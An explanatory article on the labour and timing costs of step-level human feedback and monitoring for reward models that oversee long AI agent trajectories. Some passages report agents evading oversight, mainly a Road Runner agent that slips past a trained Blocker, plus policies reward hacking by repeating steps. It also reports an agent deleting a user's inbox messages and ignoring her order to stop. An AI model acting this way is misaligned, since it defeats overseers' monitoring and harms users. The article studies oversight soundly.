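# The cost of step-by-step human feedback for reward models that supervise long agent trajectories

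## Reward models, agent trajectories and the feedback they learn from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the behaviour of another AI system. People judge a sample of that behaviour, and the reward model learns to predict their judgements. Its predictions are then used in place of human judgements, because people could never read everything an AI system produces during training. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, traces the method's use in language models to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. Its developers trained a reward model on human preferences and used its scores to tune the language model. Answers in that period were about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and each judgement covered a whole answer.

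An agent is an AI model that works on a task by taking actions, such as tool calls or file edits, and reading the results. A step is one action and the reasoning attached to it. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, from the instruction to the last step, and can contain a hundred steps or more. A person can judge every step, which costs more the longer the agent works, or judge the trajectory as a whole, which doesn't show which steps made it succeed or fail.

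### From human judgements to a score

People usually give their judgements in one of two forms: they mark a piece of behaviour as good or bad, or they look at two pieces and pick the better one. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, set out the standard mathematics for both. For good-or-bad marks, a neural network f reads the task x and the steps so far, s₁ to sₜ, and produces a raw number. The sigmoid function σ, which is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), squeezes this number into the range between 0 and 1:

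rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁, …, sₜ))

The person's mark on step t is yₜ, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. Training adjusts the network to lower the penalty −yₜ log rₜ − (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ), which is small when the score rₜ is close to the mark. If the person marked the step as bad, the penalty is about 0.1 for a score of 0.1 and 2.3 for a score of 0.9, so confident mistakes are penalized most.

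For comparisons, the model predicts the probability that a person will prefer behaviour u to behaviour v:

P(u preferred to v) = σ(f(u) − f(v))

If two attempts have raw scores of 1.5 and −0.5, the formula gives an 88% probability that the person prefers the first. If the person chose the second, training lowers the first score and raises the second. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a comparison doesn't show whether either attempt was good.

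A process reward model scores each step, as in the formula for rₜ. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole trajectory or to its result. In mathematics, where much of this research began, the result is a final answer. For an agent, it is often a change in another system, such as a reservation in a hotel's computer, and someone who checks only the reservation can't tell how the agent made it.

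Developers can use the finished scores to train a policy, which is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In this process, called reinforcement learning, the policy attempts tasks, the reward model scores the attempts, and an update makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can also use the scores to choose among attempts. In best-of-N selection, the policy makes N attempts at the same task and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Zheng and colleagues report from several studies that this consistently improves final results when a process reward model ranks the attempts. Best-of-N selection suits work that an agent can try out without consequences, but not tasks like booking flights, where every attempt would make a real purchase.

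A reward model can also monitor an agent as it runs. It scores each step the agent takes or proposes, and a low score halts the agent or alerts a person. This use requires a process reward model, or at least one that can score unfinished work, because a model built to score final results cannot score anything until the agent has stopped.

### One booking, judged in different ways

Suppose a user asks an agent to book return flights to Lisbon and a hotel for four nights, for no more than €700 in total. Of the two suitable hotels, the better-rated one costs €140 a night and the other costs €95. The agent takes eight steps.

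| Step | What the agent does | A person's judgement of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for return flights on the right dates | Good |
| 2 | Chooses a suitable flight at €210 | Good |
| 3 | Searches for hotels for the four nights | Good |
| 4 | Takes €140 as the price of the whole stay and picks the better-rated hotel | Bad: €140 is the price of one night |
| 5 | Adds €210 and €140 and finds €350, well under the limit | Disputable: the sum is right, one of the figures is wrong |
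| 6 | Reserves the hotel, with payment on departure | Bad: the stay will cost €560 |
| 7 | Buys the flights | Good |
| 8 | Tells the user that the trip is booked for €350 | Bad: it will cost €770 |

The right-hand column shows step-level feedback, also known as dense feedback or process supervision, in which a person judges every step. This takes eight judgements and places the original mistake at step 4. The person must also decide whether to pass step 5. One person may pass it because the arithmetic is correct, while another may fail it because the conclusion is false. A reward model trained on both judgements will learn a score somewhere in between, unless the developer has written a rule for such cases.

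Trajectory-level feedback is a single judgement on the whole record, or a preference between two records. Here the judgement is "bad", because the trip costs €70 more than the user allowed. If a second attempt took the cheaper hotel, for a total of €590, a person comparing the two would prefer the second. Either way the feedback is sparse, because it doesn't mention step 4. When the person looks only at the result, researchers also call this outcome supervision. A person who checked this result hastily might even judge it "good", since the flights and hotel are booked for the right dates and the hotel hasn't charged anything yet.

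Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps caused a trajectory's success or failure. The simplest training methods avoid it by applying the final verdict equally to every step, so the sound flight search at step 1 receives the same penalty as the misread price. Zhang makes the same point about longer tasks, where a wrong tool call at turn 3 is penalized no more than the dozens of correct actions after it.

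In Zhang's more exact formulation, a step's credit is the expected difference in final reward between taking that step and taking an alternative, with the agent starting from the same situation and running the task to its end each time. Suppose an agent that reads the price correctly at step 4 goes on to meet the budget nine times in ten, and an agent that misreads it never does. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the misreading has a credit of −0.9. Replacing the search at step 3 with an equally good one would change almost nothing, so the original search has a credit near zero. The credit depends on which alternative is chosen and on how the agent carries on afterwards. Measuring it also requires restoring the earlier situation accurately, and giving the model its old text again does not do that if the hotel has changed its prices in the meantime.

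Step-level feedback supplies much of this information directly, but denser feedback does not always train a better agent. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how agents learn from their surroundings, associates trajectory-level rewards with more stable training. It finds that step-level rewards help more in tasks with a tight logical structure, such as coding, than in creative writing. Step rewards also encourage reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores by trivial means. If the travel agent received a point for each good step, it could repeat the flight search twenty times and get twenty points. Huang and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to reward the change in score from one step to the next and cap large jumps, so that a repeated search that leaves the score unchanged gets no reward.

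### How the number of judgements grows

For n trajectories of T steps each, the numbers of human judgements are:

step-level feedback: n × T  
trajectory-level feedback: n

Judging every step takes T times as many judgements as judging whole trajectories, where T is the number of steps in a trajectory. In the booking example, T is eight. According to Zhang, agents' trajectories in reinforcement learning run from 10 to more than 100 turns. A turn is one response from the model and the environment's reply, which is roughly a step. Zhang also cites a setup on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. At that length, 1,000 trajectories need about 64,000 step judgements or 1,000 trajectory judgements. When trajectories differ in length, the number of step judgements is the sum of their lengths instead of n × T.

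The formula counts judgements but not the time they take. Judging a trajectory takes a person longer than judging a step, sometimes much longer, so the saving in working time is smaller than T. T also depends on how the trajectory is divided, since a step can be a turn, a segment or a token. Zheng and colleagues describe a method, AdaptiveStep, that sets the boundaries between steps according to the model's own confidence. Step counts from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

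Agents' tasks have meanwhile become much longer. METR, which evaluates AI systems' capabilities, measures this with the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It also found that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

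Those 27 hours are the time a skilled person would need to do the task. They don't measure the agent's running time or number of steps, and no fixed rate converts them into either. They also don't measure how long a person would need to check the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the horizon as the time an agent can work alone. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write in one attempt what a programmer would build up by trial and error, and they have less to look up. A 27-hour task may thus take an agent a few hours.

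The human times are estimates. For most of its earlier tasks, METR paid skilled contractors to do the work and averaged the times of their successful attempts, but the contractors knew less about each project than someone employed on it would. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous forum writer who reanalysed METR's data, calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual contractors would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size on the newer tasks could change the 27-hour figure to as little as about 12 hours or as much as about 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, so the estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves.

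### Where the cost falls

Human judgements can enter at three points in an agent's life, and n × T means something different at each.

One use of step-by-step human feedback is to train the reward model. People label stored trajectories, as they did for PRM800K, a dataset of human judgements on the steps of mathematical solutions. The developer decides how many to label, many people can work in parallel, and a delay of a few days doesn't make a label less useful. The total cost is large but finite. However, training changes the policy, and the changed policy gets into situations that the labelled data do not contain. When the overlap between the policy's situations and the labelled data (called state-action coverage) shrinks, the developer may need to buy new labels.

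During policy training the developer has less freedom to choose n, because every attempt needs a reward. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, has the policy make a group of attempts at each task and compares their rewards. With a thousand tasks, eight attempts at each and 64 steps per attempt, one pass through the tasks produces 8,000 trajectories and 512,000 steps. A reward model can score them all with no human labour beyond what went into its training data, but an error it learned from a few hundred labels can then affect half a million scores. For some tasks, such as mathematics with a known answer, developers can check the result with a program instead of using a reward model.

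In live operation, the timing of feedback matters as much as its quantity. To keep the trip within the €700 limit, a person had to notice the misread price after step 4 and before the agent reserved the hotel at step 6, which might be a few seconds later. A label written the next morning is still good training data, but it comes too late to prevent the reservation. For a person to judge every step before it takes effect, someone has to be available whenever the agent acts, or the agent has to wait. This need lasts as long as the agent is in service and grows with the number of agents running at once.

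## What it costs a person to judge an agent's steps

Much of the evidence for step-level feedback comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of a language model's solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels across 75,000 solutions, or roughly eleven per solution.

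Labellers marked each step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, such as a step that was technically valid but a poor idea. Developers could later count the neutral steps as good or bad. A labeller who hesitated over step 5 of the Lisbon booking, where the sum was right but one of the figures was wrong, could have marked it neutral and left the decision to the developer.

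The labels used for training stop at the first incorrect step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule partly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision fair. If a solution is correct, labeling the whole solution and labeling each step provide the same information, that every step is correct. If it is incorrect, the step labels add only the position of the first mistake. The rule also limits the labeler's work. Without an answer key, a person has to find a mistake to establish that a solution is wrong, and the step labels require them to find only the first one.

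Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model on these labels and multiplied its step scores to score a whole solution. Ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of 0.90. If one of the ten drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.18.

Lightman and colleagues tested the process reward model with best-of-N selection, in which it chose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. It picked one with the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and the process model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process model scored 72.9% and the outcome model 63.8%.

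The two models had learned from different solutions, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of the type of feedback. The outcome model's training set was about ten times larger, and a program had graded its solutions by final answer. Collecting enough human labels for a controlled comparison was too expensive, so Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller models on identical sets of solutions. Models trained on step-level feedback did better at every dataset size. Using the same substitute for human labellers, they also estimated that labelling well-chosen solutions makes each label about 2.6 times as useful. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had found that both kinds of feedback gave similar final performance on easier, grade-school problems.

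### Why an agent's steps are harder to judge

A step in a mathematical solution usually contains everything a labeller needs to judge it. In one problem from PRM800K's labelling screen, a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The solution calls the numerator x, writes the denominator as 3x − 7, sets x/(3x − 7) equal to 2/5, and gets 5x = 2(3x − 7). Anyone who knows school algebra can check each line against the one above it in a few seconds.

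To judge step 4 of the Lisbon booking, however, a person has to open the hotel's page and find out whether €140 is the price of one night or of four. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of work for Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed trajectories from systems in which several agents take turns on one task. When an agent had searched the web, the labellers had to go through its browser history and visit each site to tell whether the site lacked the information or the agent had overlooked it.

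The record may also leave out what the agent was responding to. Who&When's logs contain the agents' outputs but not the instructions and messages each agent received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed all 184 failures and concluded that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably find the responsible step from the outputs alone. They reran one such case to restore its missing inputs, and most of the ambiguity disappeared. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, records inputs as well as outputs, which makes the labels more reliable but gives the labeller more to read.

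A person can find some errors only by following a figure through many steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that closely resembles the Lisbon booking. Starting at step 73, a travel-planning agent recorded nightly prices as the totals for two-night stays. It then built a plan on the wrong figures and checked the budget. One check led it to correct the food and activity costs, but not the lodging total. A labeller who looked only at the later steps would see a careful budget review. In half of the benchmark's 1,140 failed trajectories, the original error lies 48 or more steps before the end.

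A wrong step can also look ordinary. In one example from *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent using a desktop computer to audit subscriptions skipped seven real payment profiles at step 14 and made up the charges. The invented figures went into a saved memo and, 50 steps later, into a draft post. Nothing on the screen signals the error, so a labeller has to compare the figures with the billing records to find it.

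The rule of stopping at the first mistake also works less well for agents. A false line in a proof usually spoils the lines that depend on it, but an agent that searches for the wrong dates can notice and search again. If the labels end at the wrong search, they don't teach a reward model that the correction was good. LongRCA Bench's labellers therefore looked for the earliest decisive error that was still unrepaired at the end, which they could confirm only by reading the rest of the trajectory. In Who&When, an error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, so a labeller has to imagine how the rest of the task would have gone.

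### How long people take

Who&When's three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on their labels. They first divided the trajectories equally among themselves. For each one, they named the responsible agent, the step of the decisive error and the reason for it, and noted whether they were sure. Between 15% and 30% of each expert's labels were uncertain. The three then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, and each checked another's work. One system's logs were so long and hard to label that Zhang and colleagues included only 30 of its attempts at GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants.

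The total of 84.3 hours for 184 trajectories comes to 27.5 minutes per trajectory for all three experts together. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), which compares the labelling costs of several such datasets at an assumed wage of $20 an hour, mistakenly gives this as the time "per annotator". Its cost estimate of about $9.20 per trajectory is still right, because it covers 27.5 minutes of work in total. If each expert had spent 27.5 minutes on every trajectory, the cost would be $27.50.

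The most expensive entry in the comparison is TRAIL, a 2025 dataset by Deshpande and colleagues that lists the errors in each trajectory and where they occur. According to Ma and colleagues, the first labeller took 35 minutes on average and four rounds of checking took 20 minutes each, for a total of 115 minutes, or about $38 per trajectory. The cheap entries use machines for most of the labelling. For MAST, a dataset of failure types, a model judge cost $1.80 per trajectory on average, plus an unknown amount of human checking. MAADBench's own labels cost almost nothing because its tasks come with a known correct result for every action.

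Most of these projects asked people to find errors, which is less work than judging every step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. For its dataset, MP-Bench, three experts each marked every step of all 289 trajectories as a cause of failure or not. For the steps they blamed, they also explained the error and described what the agent should have done. Each expert spent about 31 minutes per trajectory where the average length was 33 steps, and about 14 minutes where it was 8. The experts spent 346 hours in total on about 6,500 steps. Since all three judged each step, one judgement took just over a minute and would cost about 35 cents at $20 an hour.

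| Dataset and task | Labelling time per trajectory | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| MP-Bench, 8 steps on average: mark every step | 3 × 14 = 42 minutes | $14 |
| MP-Bench, 33 steps on average: mark every step | 3 × 31 = 93 minutes | $31 |
| Who&When, 22 steps on average: find the decisive error | 27.5 minutes for all three experts | $9 |
| TRAIL: list the errors | 35 + (4 × 20) = 115 minutes | $38 |
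| LongRCA Bench, 156 steps on average: find the original error | 30–40 minutes for one labeller | $10–13 |

Labelling LongRCA Bench seems to have taken little time for the length of its trajectories, which averaged 156 steps. The labellers, 22 graduate students in computer science, typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on each trajectory, or about 13 seconds per step. They had summaries of the agents' activity, written by a language model, that did not identify where the error was. The logs average about 182,000 characters. At six characters to a word and 250 words a minute, reading one in full would take about two hours, so the students must have skimmed parts of the logs or relied on the summaries to decide where to look.

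A labeller can reasonably skim to find one error, but has to read every step to mark them all. Reading 156 steps in two hours works out to about 47 seconds per step, not counting time spent checking web pages. MP-Bench's minute per step is therefore plausible for longer trajectories, although none of these studies measured it at that length.

### How often people agree

Even after spending this time, annotators often disagree. In LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues had more than one person label 294 of the trajectories, which gave 310 pairs of labels. The two people chose the same step in 40.3% of the pairs, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%.

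In most of these disagreements, the labellers had different explanations of the failure, not just different views of exactly where a mistake began. The two answers were within five steps of each other in only 31 of the 185 pairs that differed. The median distance between the chosen steps was zero when two labellers blamed the same agent and 42 when they blamed different agents. A developer therefore can't fix the problem by averaging the answers or accepting ones that are a few steps apart.

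Skimming may account for some of this, but MP-Bench's experts examined every step and also disagreed. Of the steps that at least one of them blamed for a failure, all three blamed 16.2%, two blamed 27.8%, and only one blamed 56.1%. These shares imply that when one expert blamed a step, a second expert also blamed it a little under half the time. In and colleagues argue that many such differences are legitimate. In their example, one analyst expects an agent to search the web before writing code, while another accepts writing code first, so they place the failure at different steps.

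Written rules help only if projects use the same ones. Suppose an agent invents a fact and, two steps later, a second agent whose job is to check facts lets it through. Chen and colleagues assign this failure to the second agent's step, because the system could still have recovered until then. LongRCA Bench's rules assign it to the step that introduced the error. Two careful labellers, each following one set of rules, would always disagree about such a failure, and a reward model trained on both datasets would receive contradictory labels.

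People agree more often on broader questions. LongRCA Bench's labellers named the same responsible agent in 66.1% of pairs and the same step in 40.3%. TraceElephant's labellers also agreed more on the agent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, than on the step, with 0.64. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. However, TraceElephant reports that its three labellers divided the trajectories among themselves in the first round of labelling, so it is unclear how many trajectories its figures are based on.

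The highest agreement, up to 98.6%, comes from the study of computer-use agents, in which Hu and colleagues had ten graduate researchers check trajectories against yes-or-no criteria for a completed task and look for the original error. That is more than twice the agreement on finding an error in LongRCA Bench, but the gap doesn't measure how much more reliable it is to judge completion, because the tasks differ and 98.6% is the best result from a review that covered several questions. Two people guessing at random would also agree half the time on a yes-or-no question, but less than 1% of the time when picking one of 156 steps.

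Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose two labellers each mark 90% of steps as good. Even if they mark at random, they will agree on 82% of steps (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.44. Most steps in a typical trajectory are sound, so labellers can agree on a high percentage of steps while disagreeing about the bad ones. The same caution applies to AgentProcessBench's 89.1% agreement on the steps of much shorter trajectories. Hu and colleagues report kappas of 0.77 to 0.88, which are high even after this correction.

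*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, reports still higher kappas, from 0.78 to 0.94. A language model first drafted the labels and cited its evidence. Two people then independently read each failed trajectory, checked the draft and decided on the final labels. Reading the same draft may account for part of their agreement, and the kappas can't separate that part from the rest.

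### The cost of labelling 10,000 trajectories

The cost of step-level feedback is the number of judgements multiplied by the time each takes and the labeller's pay:

cost = n × T × k × (m / 60) × w

As before, n × T is the number of steps to judge. Each step is judged by k people, each judgement takes m minutes, and w is the hourly wage. At one minute per step, one person takes 2.6 hours to judge a trajectory of 156 steps. For 10,000 trajectories, that is 26,000 hours, or $520,000 at $20 an hour. Thirteen people could do this in a year, working 2,000 hours each. They would produce 1.56 million labels, nearly twice as many as in PRM800K, but for less than a seventh as many attempts.

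Ma and colleagues assume a wage of $20, which is probably low for this work. The three experts hired by In and colleagues had five, seven and more than ten years of experience in AI. They were recruited through a freelance marketplace, interviewed and tested on sample trajectories. The higher wages below are illustrative, and the table uses the same time for a second or third labeller as for the first.

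| Hourly wage | One labeller per step | Two labellers | Three labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $520,000 | $1.04 million | $1.56 million |
| $50 | $1.3 million | $2.6 million | $3.9 million |
| $100 | $2.6 million | $5.2 million | $7.8 million |

The estimate of one minute per step is the least certain number in the calculation. Labellers spent less time per step on MP-Bench's longer trajectories than on its shorter ones, perhaps because they have to understand each task only once. A straight line through the averages for the two groups gives about 8.6 minutes per trajectory plus 41 seconds per step. At that rate, a 156-step trajectory would take 1.9 hours to label, and 10,000 of them would cost about $382,000 with one labeller each. But two points are too few to test whether the relationship is linear, and the two groups came from different kinds of systems.

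The type of work can raise the cost. The software-repair trajectories in LongRCA Bench average 287 steps and about 450,000 characters. At a minute per step, labelling one would take 4.8 hours, and reading its full text at 250 words a minute would take about five. At $20 an hour, labelling 10,000 of them would cost about $960,000, again with one labeller per step.

A developer could save money by having labellers stop at the decisive error, as PRM800K's labels stop at the first mistake. In LongRCA Bench, the decisive error comes on average 42% of the way through a failed trajectory, with the benchmark's five task sources weighted equally, so labels that ended there would leave out more than half the steps. The saving in time would be smaller, because the labeller still has to read on to see whether the agent repaired the error. A reward model also needs successful trajectories, which would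 bring no saving because they contain no decisive error.

Asking labellers only for the position of the original error is cheaper. At 35 minutes per trajectory, having one person label each of 10,000 trajectories costs about $117,000. But labellers agree on the exact position only 40% of the time, so many developers would want a second opinion. If two people label every trajectory and two experts review the 60% on which they differ, each taking 35 minutes, the average rises to about 112 minutes per trajectory, close to TRAIL's 115, and the total cost to about $373,000. Developers would then have one error position per failed trajectory and no judgement on the other 155 steps.

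Research groups find much smaller amounts of labelling too expensive. Zhao and colleagues had about 1,800 trajectories with just over 63,000 steps, and they called manual labelling alone "prohibitively expensive". At a minute per step and $20 an hour, one labeller could have judged every step for about $21,000.

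## Why human feedback at every step cannot keep up with a running agent

A running agent has to slow down if a person judges each step, whereas people can label stored trajectories later. A trained process reward model can score a step about as fast as a small language model can read it and write a short answer. *FLARE* (2026) describes one that follows a coding agent one step behind. Delays still arise when the reward model needs new human labels because the policy, its tools or its tasks have changed.

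### Reviewing one agent, or a hundred

Suppose an agent takes a step every 10 seconds and a reviewer needs 60 seconds to judge it, which is about what MP-Bench's experts took. A step every 10 seconds is not unusually fast. Anthropic found that each user prompt to its coding agent, Claude Code, leads to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn, from when Claude Code starts working until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. Because one figure is an average and the other a median, they suggest only a rough pace of several seconds per action.

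If the agent waits for each verdict, every step takes 70 seconds instead of 10, so the agent works at a seventh of its normal speed. With a for the agent's time per step and r for the reviewer's:

slowdown = (a + r) / a

If an agent takes 10 seconds per step and a human takes a minute to review each one, review would lengthen a 156-step trajectory, the average in LongRCA Bench, from 26 minutes to just over three hours. The same reviewer would slow down an agent that takes two seconds per step by a factor of 31, compared with 7 for the slower agent.

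If the agent doesn't wait for each verdict, the reviewer falls behind. In an hour the agent takes 360 steps and the reviewer judges 60. The delay grows by 50 seconds with each step, so the verdict on step 100 arrives about 83 minutes after the step.

Six reviewers taking turns could keep pace with one agent. For N agents that never pause:

reviewers = N × r / a

Supervising 100 agents this way takes 600 people at any moment. Over a full year, that is 5.26 million hours of work, or about 2,630 people working 2,000 hours each, and it costs $105 million at $20 an hour. The estimate is low, because someone who judges every sixth step still has to find out what happened in the other five. Even with enough people to prevent a backlog, each judgement would arrive a minute after its step, when the agent has already taken six more.

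Fewer reviewers would be needed if the agents paused for each verdict. About 86 reviewers would be busy at any moment, but the 100 agents would do only as much work as 14 agents running without pauses.

### Late feedback

Late feedback can be attached to the wrong step. Suppose a person watching the Lisbon booking says "no, too expensive" a few seconds after the agent reserves the hotel. By then the agent may be buying the flights, which were fine. A form that records a step number with each verdict avoids this confusion, but a spoken "no" or a button press doesn't include a step number.

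*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) addresses this problem with TAMER, a method for training an agent with live human feedback. A trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. TAMER learns to predict this signal for each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The agent can still use these predictions after the trainer leaves, which makes TAMER an early relative of today's reward models.

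Knox and Stone assume that each key press refers to one recent step, and they spread the credit according to how likely each step is to be the one meant. Let f(x) be the probability density of a person reacting x seconds after an event. A step that began tᵢ seconds ago and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds ago receives the credit

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

The agent's recent steps share the credit for each key press, and their shares add up to 1. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. The trainer's assumed reaction time is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If the trainer presses a key just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because the trainer could not have reacted to it so quickly. The step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

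Live human feedback can teach an agent quickly when a trainer can see at a glance whether an action was good. In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could judge individual placements. Their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game, when other published methods had learned little or nothing. Some of those methods later cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the approach to the raw pixels of an Atari bowling game, and its agents outperformed their trainers after seven minutes of training.

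Knox and Stone report that a trainer can label specific actions when steps are several seconds apart. That is enough time for Tetris, but a person may need ten seconds to judge a flight search and five minutes to check a price on a hotel's page. If a feedback signal could refer to any action from ten seconds to five minutes earlier, an agent that acts every ten seconds has taken 29 steps in that window. Dividing the credit evenly gives each step about 3%. Knox and Stone left tasks with partly hidden behaviour or delayed results for future work, and an agent's tasks often have both.

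Even feedback on the right step can come too late to prevent harm. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples of actions that an agent cannot undo. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an incident in which an agent began deleting messages from a safety researcher's real inbox, even though she had told it to confirm before acting, and did not stop when she told it to.

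Even with fast machine scoring, *FLARE*'s model can redirect the agent's next action but cannot undo a tool operation that has already run. The agent therefore has to wait for a verdict before taking an irreversible action. Some systems can give the reviewer more time. A backup makes a deleted file recoverable, and a mail program that holds outgoing messages for five minutes gives a person that long to stop one.

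### A person watching every action

In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person reviewed every action a learning agent proposed in three Atari games. If the action would cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, the person replaced it with a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then used the person's decisions to train a "Blocker", an image classifier that replaced the person.

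The human phase lasted about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down so that the person could keep up. The Blocker then watched for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time C as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs in its training data. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives a little over four hours.

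The human time for Pong was short because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been this careful from the start, a person would have had to watch continuously for 110 days to teach it one simple rule. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every kind of ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that this would take at least a year of human time. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, watching those frames would take about two and a half years without a break.

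The formula also gives a rough estimate of the review time for a modern agent. Suppose a reviewer needs 60 seconds per step, one step in 10,000 is a serious error, and 120 examples are enough. Review would then take 20,000 hours, or ten people working for a year. A better agent makes fewer serious errors, so collecting the same number of examples takes longer. Real errors are also more varied than a paddle in the wrong place, so 120 examples would probably be too few.

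In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without a single catastrophe. Agents that received a large penalty for catastrophes but were not blocked never stopped causing them altogether, in Pong because they forgot what they had learned as training continued. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place permanently. The experiment also used only catastrophes that an overseer could avert at the last moment. Many agent errors, like those in LongRCA Bench, begin too early for that.

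### When labels go out of date

In the third game, Road Runner, the agent found a way around the first Blocker. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but an agent can gain points by dying at the right moment, because it then replays an easy part of the game. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent began running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not intervene, apparently because it had not learned to recognise danger in that position, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

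Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame but did not stop. The corrections were quick because the frames were simple images and the researchers knew what to look for.

Any reward model can become less accurate as its policy keeps learning and reaches unfamiliar situations. Suppose a model judges 98% of steps correctly in situations like those in its training data and 70% in unfamiliar ones. If 2% of the policy's steps are unfamiliar, the model judges about 97% of all steps correctly. If training raises the unfamiliar share to 30%, its accuracy falls to about 90%. The damage can be greater than this drop in average accuracy, because training also reinforces behaviour that the model wrongly scores highly.

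New tools and tasks can cause the same problem even if the policy stays the same. If the hotel site in the Lisbon example starts charging at the time of booking, a reservation that was easy to cancel becomes a purchase, and labels from the old site no longer apply. Oh and colleagues note that process reward models trained for one domain often fail to generalise to other tasks or environments. The Road Runner example instead shows a policy drifting within one task, and its reward model was a small image classifier from 2017. Reward models built on today's language models may handle more unfamiliar situations than that classifier did, so neither source settles how often they need new labels.

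The standard remedy is to label the current policy's behaviour. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human overseer back whenever the agent's behaviour starts to shift. Suppose a developer has people label 200 new trajectories of 64 steps each after every round of training. At a minute per step, this takes 213 hours of labour, or more than a full working day for a team of twenty. Training must either stop until they finish or continue with an outdated reward model.

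Robotics researchers have long collected human corrections in the situations the learner itself gets into. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several such methods. In DAgger, an expert labels what the right action would have been, and in HG-DAgger, a supervisor decides when to take control. RLIF treats the moment a person intervenes as a negative reward, so the robot can learn from the interruption even if the correction was clumsy.

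These methods need far fewer human judgements than there are steps, but they don't reduce the operator's time by as much. *UniIntervene++* points out that the operator generally still has to monitor the robot, choose when to intervene and supply the correction, so someone who intervenes twice in an hour still has to watch for the whole hour. If the operator looks away and misses an error, the record shows no intervention, just as it would for a good action. *UniIntervene++* uses a second learned agent to decide when to intervene and to supply the correction, with human takeover as a fallback.

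### What happens when people approve every action

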